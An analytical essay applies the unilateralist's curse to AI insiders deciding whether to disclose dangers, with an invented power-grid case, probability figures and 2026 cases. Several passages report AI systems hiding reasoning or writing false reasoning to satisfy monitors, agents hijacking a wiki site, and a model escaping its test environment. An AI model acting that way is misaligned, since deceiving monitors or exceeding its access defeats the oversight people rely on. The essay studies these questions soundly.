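# The unilateralist's curse and disclosure decisions by AI insiders

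## What AI insiders know and what they can disclose

The unilateralist's curse arises when each of several people can take the same action alone. Whoever thinks best of the action takes it, even if everyone else considers it a mistake, so the group acts too often although all of its members mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem and proposed that people in this position defer to the group to some degree. The argument may apply to AI insiders, who are current or former employees or contractors of AI companies with non-public knowledge from that work. Some of that knowledge concerns dangers to people outside the company. Whether insiders should defer is harder to decide than usual, because their employer has a large say in what counts as too dangerous to disclose.

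In an invented example, an AI company has trained a new model but not yet released it. In routine safety tests, staff find that the model can break into the systems that control power grids if a user gives it a short instruction. About a hundred employees know: the testers, some of the engineers who trained the model, the security team, and the managers who will decide on release. The company has told nobody outside while it works on safeguards, but any one of these employees could make the finding public.

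Real companies have come close to this. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies and reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, had earlier imagined a similar case, in which a safety test shows that a model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company then releases the model with safeguards that its staff think are easy to get round, and misstates the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold still think it highly uncertain that the company would have broken any law. The company with the power-grid finding has so far done nothing as bad, so its hundred employees face a less obvious choice.

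### Knowledge that outsiders lack

Test results are the clearest example of inside knowledge. Before a release, staff try to make a model do harm and record how far they succeed. Mills's sources described internal tests in which the newest models were difficult or impossible to contain, and some models hid their reasoning or wrote false reasoning that would satisfy the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't repeat these tests while the model stays inside the company.

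Insiders also learn of security failures. In one incident, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months, and the public found out only when independent researchers revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). By the start of October 2026, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misconduct by its agents.

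Training methods can matter a great deal for safety, but they are even harder to see from outside, since a finished model does not show how its makers built it. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step, so monitors can read it and catch a plan to break the rules. Some possible designs would make that reasoning harder to read or remove it altogether. An engineer would know that her company was moving to such a design long before customers could notice.

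Insiders also know about their companies' plans. According to Mills, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have argued over whether to stop releasing the most capable models and use them only in-house, and whether to train new ones at all. Keeping a model in-house also concerns the public, because unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

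Outsiders have few other ways to learn what insiders know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry, including on pre-release testing and on safety and security practices. The law professor Katyal adds in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that companies' property rights over their algorithms shield the algorithms from scrutiny, even in court. Companies do give outside evaluators access, but they set the terms. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, six days of access, which critics considered too short and too limited. Regulators began to push harder in the autumn of 2026, when California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety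 practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

For now, staff remain an important source. Bullock and Arnold, arguing for a whistleblower law, think the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones able to identify its risks. The German wiki affair is a counterexample, since outsiders uncovered it unaided, but the agents in that case had acted on the open internet, where the power-grid finding has left no trace.

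Insiders also have gaps in their knowledge. A tester who watched the model break into a simulated grid may not know what the company's lawyers have told the government, or how close the engineers are to a fix. The hundred employees all know the same fact, but each knows different parts of its context.

### From an internal report to full publication

Disclosure means passing information or a warning to anyone not already entitled to it, from a regulator or outside evaluator to the whole public. An internal report doesn't quite meet this definition, because managers and directors are entitled to the company's own test results. It is still included here as the mildest option, since most insiders would consider it first. The hundred employees have at least six options.

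| Act | Who receives it | What an insider in the example might pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Managers, the safety team, the board | The whole test record |
| Report to a regulator | Government officials | The finding, with as much of the record as they ask for |
| Briefing to an outside evaluator | A few specialists | Enough detail to check the test |
| Public statement of opinion | Everyone | A warning that the company's models are becoming dangerous, without the finding |
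| Leak to a journalist | A reporter, then the reporter's readers | The finding, perhaps with documents, but without the insider's name |
| Full publication | Everyone | The whole record, including the weaknesses that the model exploited |

The size of a disclosure's audience and its level of detail vary independently. An insider may give a regulator the full record, or tell millions of people a single sentence. The categories also overlap. Saunders (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI, gave testimony to the US Senate that was both a report to a legislature and a public statement of opinion. He told the senators he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own.

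Even a statement of opinion, which seems the mildest way of going public, can hint at confidential information, because listeners know where the speaker worked and may guess that she has seen something in particular. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All*, reported that two Google DeepMind researchers had resigned. Bilal Chughtai warned that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and Josh Engels said that advanced systems could cause serious harm in five years. Neither warning, as reported, contains a company secret. But if one of the hundred resigned tomorrow and spoke of her fears for the power grid, her audience could work out the rest without seeing the test record.

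People even dispute whether some acts are disclosures. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the three replied that their contacts with outsiders had been part of their jobs. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and they wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies for that investigation. Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported their view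 that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety, which the company disputes. At the time of the firings the public did not know what information had been shared or with whom, so an outsider could not judge whether the recipients were entitled to it.

The same letter discusses a leak that divided people who care about safety. The Information, a technology news outlet, had published an article about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues denied that they were the source and said they did not know who was. They also objected to the leak, because the article had undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree to limits on such designs. The leaker's motives are unknown, but he or she quite possibly thought the public ought to know and wanted the same thing as the three researchers.

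Most of these acts can breach a contract or break the law. In a nondisclosure agreement, an employee promises not to share the company's confidential information. In a nondisparagement agreement, she promises not to criticise the company, sometimes even when the criticism is based on public facts. Trade-secret law also protects a company against people who would give its valuable technical secrets to competitors.

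In 2024 news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold think a court might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but they add that the mere threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet. A few people disclose anyway. Katyal gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his nondisclosure agreements by describing how Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. A series of federal inquiries followed.

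Legal protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. Charlie Bullock, whom Nolan quotes on the OpenAI firings, says that California protects employees from dismissal when they report to the government or within the company, but not when they go to private groups or the press.

In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues) asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns about risk. In return, they agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily and that trade secrets deserve protection. They also agreed that an insider should first use an adequate anonymous route to the company's board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organisation if the company offers one, and should remain free to go to the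 public if it does not. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

### When true information does harm

Apart from any contract, an insider may have reason to stay silent because disclosure itself could cause harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Of the dozens of kinds it describes, two matter most for AI insiders.

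A data hazard comes from specific details that others can copy or use. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In the power-grid example, the data hazard comes from the test record, which describes weaknesses in real control software. An attacker could exploit those weaknesses without access to the model.

An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. The idea of using fission to make a bomb might have been all a well-prepared physicist needed, and sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to achieve it. Suppose the public learns only that some model can break into power grids when given a short instruction. Rival developers now know that the capability is within reach, and criminals and hostile governments have a reason to try the same thing with whatever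 models they already have.

An insider can reduce a data hazard by leaving out the detail, as Balesni said he did, or by giving it only to a regulator. An idea hazard is much harder to avoid, because the harm could come from people simply learning that the model has a dangerous capability, which is what she wants to warn them about. If she makes the warning vague enough to be harmless, it may also be too vague for anyone to act on.

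Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt concludes that the secret is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If the company in the power grid example fired an employee for talking about the idea, it might spread the idea faster than she could have.

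Calling a finding an information hazard also doesn't settle whether disclosing it would be wrong. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm, but he expressly declined to estimate how serious the harms are or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. His typology even includes the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's intellectual property. An executive who calls the power-grid finding an information hazard may therefore be using the term correctly, as Bostrom defines it, while being mainly concerned about competitors.

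### Whose judgment should decide

The hundred employees agree about what the model can do but disagree about what would happen if the world found out. One of the testers believes that grid operators could close the worst gaps within weeks if somebody told them, and that every day of silence helps the first attacker who finds the same weaknesses. An engineer who used to work for an electricity company knows how slowly such firms replace their equipment, and expects publication to help attackers long before it helps anyone else. A manager thinks the safeguards will be ready in a month and sees no reason to alarm people before then. The three disagree because they have different experience and are guessing about effects that nobody can observe in advance, not because any of them is lying or protecting a bonus.

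Real insiders often disagree in this way. Some of the people who spoke to Mills think researchers can still work out how to control the most advanced models, while others think companies should stop training new ones entirely. Several suspect their executives of putting profit first. The companies deny being careless. OpenAI points to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic says it may hold a model back even if doing so harms its own interests.

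In the example, the tester can publish without anyone's consent. If she does, the engineer and the manager cannot undo it, even if their doubts were well founded. If she defers to the other ninety-nine, she may be following people who have less reason to worry than she does, or more reason to please their employer. If she leaves the decision to the company, it will be made by the party with the most to lose from the news. Saunders told the Senate that when an organisation builds technology that puts everyone at risk, the public and the scientific community must be involved in deciding how to reduce that risk. This is difficult when the public does not yet know there is a decision to make.

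## Why the insider most in favour of disclosure decides for everyone

Even if the tester decides not to publish, another employee who thinks as she does may publish next week. The finding stays inside the company only as long as all hundred employees independently decide not to publish it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a simple mathematical model of this kind of case, which they call a unilateralist situation. Each member of a group can take, or block, an action whatever the others think. In the model, everyone wants the action to happen if and only if it serves the common good, and it makes no difference who takes it. People differ only in how good or bad they expect the result to be, and any of them can be wrong.

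### From one person's error to the group's

Suppose the action is publishing the full test record, and that this would do more harm than good. Its true net effect on the common good, V*, is then negative, but nobody can observe it. Each of the N people who could publish makes an estimate equal to V* plus an error, d. The errors are independent, so one person's error gives no clue to anyone else's. F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x.

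An employee goes wrong if her estimate comes out above zero although V* is below it. For that to happen, her error has to be larger than the harm, so d must be greater than −V*. The probability is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

With the remaining probability, F(−V*), she rightly keeps quiet. The record stays private only if all N people keep quiet. Because their errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them wrongly publishes is therefore

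P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

The outcome depends only on the highest estimate. If it is below zero, so are all the others, and nobody publishes. If it is above zero, the person who made it publishes, however low the other ninety-nine are.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate figures by drawing the errors from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. About two-thirds of errors are then smaller than one unit. A disclosure with V* = −1 is a fairly hard case because its harm is about as large as the typical error in judging it.

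One person deciding alone gets that case wrong 15.9% of the time. If more people decide, each just as reliable, the probability that at least one of them gets it wrong is 49.9% with four people (which the paper rounds to "passing 50%"), 57.8% with five and 82% with ten.

A hundred employees could publish the power-grid finding. If publishing it is a clearer mistake, with V* = −2, each employee has a 97.7% chance of judging correctly, and on average only two or three get it wrong. A staff poll would show overwhelming opposition to publishing, but there is a 90% chance that at least one person publishes anyway. If the company had sent the finding to 1,000 people, there would be a 74% chance that at least one of them published it even at V* = −3, a mistake that one person alone would make about once in 740 cases.

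| True value of the disclosure | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* = −1 | 15.9% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| V* = −2 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| V* = −3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13% | 74% |

A company has some control over how many people can disclose. If only ten employees had known about the power grid finding, the probability of a harmful publication at V* = −2 would have been 21% instead of 90%, even though each of them was no more careful. Need-to-know rules rely on this effect. They may reduce the number of people who can disclose by less than a manager hopes, because former employees who remember the finding and people who hear about it informally can also disclose it.

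Larger groups are also more likely to publish bad disclosures, though the effect grows slowly with group size. The probability of publication reaches 50% at a V* of about −1.1 with five people, −2.5 with a hundred and −3.2 with a thousand. Even with a thousand people, the probability of publishing a disclosure with V* = −5 is only about 0.03%.

Disclosures of middling harm cause the greatest expected loss, which is the size of V* multiplied by the probability of publication. A slightly harmful disclosure is almost certain to happen but does little damage, while hardly anyone mistakes a disastrous one for a good idea. For one person deciding alone, the expected loss is at most about 0.17 units. For a hundred people it reaches about 1.8, when V* is close to −2.

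A group is much less likely than one person to miss a good disclosure. If V* = +1, each person has a 15.9% chance of wrongly rejecting the idea, but the group misses out only if everyone rejects it. With five people, that happens about once in 10,000 cases. If any one person can veto an action, the group instead misses good actions too often.

The probability of a harmful disclosure rises towards certainty as the group grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) proved this exception in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper that preceded the article. It may apply to some disclosures. Perhaps no employee, however badly she misread the situation, could believe that the public would gain from a ready-made tool for blacking out a city.

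The argument doesn't depend on the bell curve. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigns on behalf of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, gives a simpler example. Ten organisations each judge a tricky campaign correctly 90% of the time, and any of them can launch it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is only about 35%. If checking their reasoning internally and with outsiders cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance would rise to about 74%.

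The essay also considers actions that need two people. Some leaks may work this way, because a newspaper may want a second source before it prints a story. If two of the hundred employees had to misjudge the power-grid disclosure, the probability of publication would fall from 90% to 67% at V* = −2, and from 13% to under 1% at V* = −3. Requiring a second person therefore reduces the probability by the largest proportion for disclosures that few people would favour.

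### Good intentions and fair judgment

Nobody in the model acts for money, fame or revenge. The employee who publishes cares about the public as much as her colleagues do, and she would keep quiet if she knew V*. She doesn't have to be biased either, since people in the basic model underestimate the value of a disclosure as often as they overestimate it. The group leans towards publishing because one person's overestimate can lead her to publish, and colleagues who underestimate the value can't prevent this by staying silent.

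This makes the mistake hard for the tester to notice. She could check that her motives were decent and her reasoning as careful as usual, and still not know whether she alone had seen the situation clearly or just happened to have made the largest error.

In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues point out that optimism raises the risk of a harmful disclosure even when only one person can act. They also consider groups that lean towards caution. Suppose every employee underrates disclosure by one unit, so that a disclosure with V* = −1 looks on average like −2. Five such employees have an 11% chance of publishing, compared with 15.9% for a single unbiased person. With a hundred, the chance is 90%. General caution can cancel the curse in a small team, but a moderate amount does little in a large one.

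Historical cases fit the model less closely. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, which many others could have done but had not, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. He wanted some hunting and "a touch of home", so he wasn't acting purely for the common good. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, are a better match. In 1979 they pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and they weighed the risk of helping other countries build the bomb against the benefit of open debate. Bostrom and colleagues treat the rabbits as a clear mistake but think it may be too early to judge the article.

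Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, raised the same question about biology. After a research team synthesised horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, Lewis asked what happens if one scientist in a hundred pursues work that ought to be left alone. Only one team had to decide that the project was worthwhile, and any scientists who had held back for fear of helping bioterrorists could no longer keep the result secret.

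### The winner's curse

Economists knew a version of this problem long before 2016. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why companies earned so little from offshore oil leases. A tract of seabed holds the same amount of oil whoever drills it, but each company makes its own estimate before bidding. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win. So even if the companies' estimates are right on average, the winning estimates tend to be too high. This effect is called the winner's curse. A formal model in *On Competitive Bidding* supported the engineers' hypothesis and established it much more generally. Economists have often argued about whether the effect exists, according to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*.

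Thaler (1988) describes a classroom demonstration in which a teacher fills a jar with coins and auctions it to the students. The average bid will very probably be well below the value of the coins, because people dislike risk, but the winning bid will be above it. Similarly, a group of a hundred employees can be cautious overall and still include one who publishes when she shouldn't.

The comparison works only if the thing being valued is worth the same to everybody. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (2020), contrasts such cases with a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where bidders' valuations are a matter of taste and the highest bidder may simply want the dinner most. Similarly, if the tester favours publication because she cares more than the manager does about the public's right to know, her higher estimate may not contain an error.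 But if she favours it because she expects grid operators to respond within weeks, she is making a prediction, and the highest predictions in a group are usually too high.

The two curses also differ in who bears the loss. An oil company that overbids loses its own money, so after a few bad leases it has good reason to bid less, which economists call bid shading. A lone insider could discount her own estimate in the same way. But when she wrongly decides to publish, grid operators and their customers bear most of the loss. She may also face such a decision only once in her career, so she has little opportunity to learn from it.

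### Better on average, worse at the top

Adding competent and well-meaning people can make a result worse, even though larger groups often judge better than small ones. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for larger groups in 1785. According to his jury theorem, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be right.

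Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. Condorcet's result depends on errors cancelling out. When many people estimate the same quantity, guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low, so the average moves closer to the truth. Nothing offsets the highest estimate, and each additional person might overestimate by more than anyone has so far.

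With standard normal errors, the average of a hundred estimates is typically about 0.1 units from the true value, while the highest is about 2.5 units too high. The highest of two estimates is on average about 0.6 units too high, the highest of ten about 1.5, and the highest of a thousand about 3.2. In the power-grid example with V* = −2, the average of the employees' estimates would almost certainly lie between −2.3 and −1.7, but the most favourable employee would typically estimate the value at about +0.5 and publish.

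So the same people can do very well or very badly, depending on how their opinions turn into a decision. If five people judge a disclosure with V* = −1 and any of them can act alone, the group goes wrong 57.8% of the time. If they follow a majority vote, one of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues suggest, it does so only 3.1% of the time. People who argue that each member of a company's staff should be allowed to decide because the staff have good judgment overlook this difference.

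Independent action is sometimes useful. In *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026), several searchers each receive a private hint about which box holds a prize. If each opens the box her own hint points to, the probability that at least one finds the prize is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that any one hint is right. This is the same formula as for the curse. Opening the most popular box together never gives them a better chance, and partial conformity lowers it. Suppose ten engineers at the company were looking for a way to close the gaps in the grid software, and each had a 15.9% chance of finding one. If they worked separately, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. They would be right to ignore one another's doubts because one success is enough and a failed attempt does little harm, whereas a single mistaken decision to publish is enough to cause the harm.

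### When colleagues make the same mistake

All these figures depend on errors being independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors' errors are often not independent, because all the jurors hear the same evidence, and if it is misleading, it misleads all of them. The same is true of many expert panels. The hundred employees also all relied on one test record, and they work in the same company and talk to each other.

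Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four meanings of independence in *Independent opinions*. Which one applies depends on factors such as the evidence people share. Two employees might be independent in the sense that they never discuss the finding, yet make the same mistake because they read the same flawed summary.

Shared errors shrink the effective size of the group. If a hundred people are considering a disclosure with V* = −1 and their errors are fully independent, publication is practically certain. If half the variance in each person's error comes from a source that affects everyone equally, the probability of publication is about 84%, roughly the same as for eleven independent people. If nine-tenths of the variance is shared, it is about 41%, roughly the same as for three. If the errors are identical, all hundred people have the same estimate, and the probability of mistaken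 publication is 15.9%, the same as for one person.

Correlated errors also weaken the curse for worse disclosures. At V* = −2, the probability of publication falls from 90% with independent errors to about 38% when half the error variance is shared. An insider who judges the danger by the number of people who know the secret can therefore greatly overestimate it, and will be too pessimistic about acting if most of them would make the same errors as she would.

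However, a group whose members share the same errors judges no better than one member alone. With identical errors, the employees still go wrong 15.9% of the time, and a vote would give the same wrong answer as any one of them. Suppose the company's internal briefing wrongly states that grid operators have already fixed their systems. Almost everyone who has read it will then think publication is much safer than it is, and a poll of staff would only confirm this shared bias.

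It is hard to say how correlated the opinions of real AI insiders are. The tester and the engineer disagree because their experience differs, so their errors must be partly independent. The disputes inside Anthropic and OpenAI that Mills described also suggest that colleagues with much the same information can reach very different conclusions.

### How far apart the estimates are

The size of people's errors matters as much as the number of people. A V* of −2 means the harm is twice the standard deviation of the errors. If the hundred employees halved their errors, perhaps by learning more about how quickly grid operators make repairs, V* would be −4 for the same harm, and the probability that somebody mistakenly publishes would fall from 90% to 0.3%. If their errors doubled, V* would be −1, and somebody would almost certainly publish.

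Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that ordinary institutions often contain the damage. A researcher who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug can safely pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch side effects. Armstrong is more worried about rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. He expects the problem to be worst where there is little past experience to learn from, because people must then rely on their own models and their estimates spread widely. The power-grid finding fits this description, and after full publication no one could correct the mistake.

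### Whether people really decide this way

In the model, everyone acts on her own estimate without adjusting it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* qualifies the formal result, which is correct but applies only to people who never consider what others' inaction implies. A person who did consider it would want a higher estimate before acting.

Most people don't seem to adjust enough. *It Only Takes One* (Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Each time, several people had the same goal but different information, and any one of them could impose a risky event on the rest. Participants often did so when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known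 more.

Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of one of the games, shows that group size had little effect on players' choices. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses box B, and only one box holds a reward. Each player has a private hint and knows how reliable it is. In the simulation, which Baldava fitted to the experimental data, the typical player in a group of three chooses box B once about 76% confident that it holds the reward. In a group of a hundred, the threshold is about 78%, although the best rule for so large a group would be to wait for near certainty. As the group grows, it opens the wrong box more often.

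Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which works against the curse. Some declined to act even when acting looked worthwhile. This tendency was usually weaker than the curse, but it reduced mistaken actions when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Three testers who had kept the power-grid finding to themselves might therefore hesitate longer than any three of the hundred. An anonymous leak would presumably remove some of that hesitation, since nobody outside would know whom to blame.

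## Which disclosures by AI insiders the argument reaches

An anonymous leak of the power-grid test record is close to the situation that Bostrom and colleagues modelled. A public resignation over safety is further from it, though both count as disclosures and the same employee might consider either. The calculations so far rest on five assumptions:

- Several people can make the same disclosure, each of them alone.
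- Nobody can undo it.
- Its value is the same whoever makes it.
- One disclosure is enough, so a second changes nothing.
- Everyone who could make it wants to serve the common good.

If only one person can make a disclosure, it may still be a mistake, but the number of colleagues she has doesn't make a mistake more likely. If a disclosure's value depends on who makes it, colleagues who keep quiet may face a different choice from hers, so she can learn little from their silence. If it takes more than one disclosure to have an effect, one person's misjudgment can't decide the outcome. And a person who wants money or revenge may be more dangerous than any well-meaning colleague, but she is unlikely to defer to a group for the sake of the common good.

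Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Bostrom and colleagues think the curse is milder when someone can reverse the action, but it doesn't disappear. People still waste effort repairing the mistake, harm may occur before anyone notices the mistake, and those who disagree may keep undoing each other's work.

### Exploit details and training methods

The power-grid test record meets the conditions almost perfectly. About a hundred employees could post it, and a single post would make it public. Its details would help an attacker equally whether the tester or the manager posted it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a very similar case, in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

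The record would not stay dangerous forever, because grid operators can repair the weaknesses it describes. The harm from the leak therefore depends on how fast they make the repairs, which the tester and the engineer disagree about.

The leak of a training method can't be repaired in this way. If an engineer leaks a cheaper way to build models that hide their reasoning, rivals can use it for as long as it gives them an advantage. The three researchers fired by OpenAI objected to an article in The Information about supposed designs of this kind. Even if the article didn't explain how to build them, it may have helped rivals somewhat by showing them which direction to try.

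The group of people who can release a method may also be larger than the company's staff, because engineers elsewhere can discover it independently. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, which made a bomb conceivable. He guessed correctly that other scientists were doing similar experiments and could release the same information. At first he resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to speak. Either way, his case shows that an insider who believes only three people know a secret could be mistaken,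 since people at another company may be weighing the same decision.

A disclosure can meet every condition for the curse and still be worth making. Suppose an employee holds emails in which managers at the power-grid company dismiss the testers' findings as a nuisance. Everyone copied into the exchange could leak them, nobody could undo the leak, and genuine emails are worth about as much whoever sends them. But they contain nothing an attacker can use, and most of the damage would fall on the managers. The conditions only determine whether one person's misjudgment would decide the outcome for the whole group. If the disclosure's true value is well above zero, few people will misjudge it and the curse does little harm.

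| Disclosure | Who could make it | Can anyone undo it? | Does the speaker matter? | Is one enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit details from the test record | About a hundred employees | No, but repairs limit the harm | No | Yes |
| A training method that rivals can copy | Its engineers, and perhaps others elsewhere | No | No | Yes |
| Emails in which managers dismiss a finding | Everyone who received them | No | Hardly, if they are genuine | Usually |
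| A report to a regulator | Anyone who knows the finding | Partly, since officials can check it before they act | Somewhat | Often |
| A public warning without inside facts | Anyone, but few with much authority | Partly, since others can answer it | A great deal | Rarely |

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The best-known warning by an AI insider so far came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Revkin (2026) reprinted all seven posts in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*.

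Most of what Coxon wrote was opinion or prediction. He thought neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". He predicted that AI systems could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, and he urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

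He also made a few claims that an outsider could not have made. He wrote that executives and senior researchers who choose their words to sound sensible in the press express fear in private. He said many OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He named no one and described no incident. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

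The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Five days after the resignation, paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) put the count at 169 million views. Earlier resignations drew far less attention. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post on leaving Anthropic.

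Current employees then publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He added that developers have methods that nudge models towards better behaviour, but nothing that reliably aligns them. The plan, so far as one exists, is to make models good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive,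 Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

The employees who stayed therefore revealed more about Anthropic than the one who left. A competitor could hardly use the news that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, but a legislator might want to know it. Hubinger's estimate was less surprising than the attention it received. In a 2022 survey cited in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026), the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) stresses that Hubinger's reply was a description of the work by the person responsible for it, not a leak. It also notes that many serious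 researchers put the probability much lower, some near zero.

Critics complained that Coxon had disclosed too little. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist who covers AI, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed no non-public information about their practices. The technology writer Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear without proof and expected "terrible policy" to follow. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted screenshots, emails and specific examples that regulators could act on. She also thought his vagueness might help, because other researchers could now speak up without feeling they had to prove a case. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing nothing hidden about what the industry's leaders believe.

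Some of the evidence Forlini asked for would have been much riskier to publish than the posts. Emails about managers who ignored a warning could have strengthened Coxon's case with little risk to public safety, but a detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment might have helped somebody repeat the escape. A critic who asks an insider for proof pushes her towards the kinds of disclosure where one person's mistake is hardest to correct, so her choice of proof matters a good deal.

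### How a warning differs from a leak

Coxon's warning was not redundant, even though others had already warned of the same danger. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about it, and Lichtenberg counts at least four such exits or joint statements before September 2026. By contrast, an attacker who already has an exploit gains nothing from a second copy.

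Coxon's warning carried weight largely because he was the one giving it, and nobody else could have supplied that evidence by posting the same words. In a TIME interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Harry Booth found the departure unusual because most prominent researchers who had left with public warnings worked on safety, whereas Coxon had helped build the capabilities he feared. He had also left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, so he could not easily be accused of talking up the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

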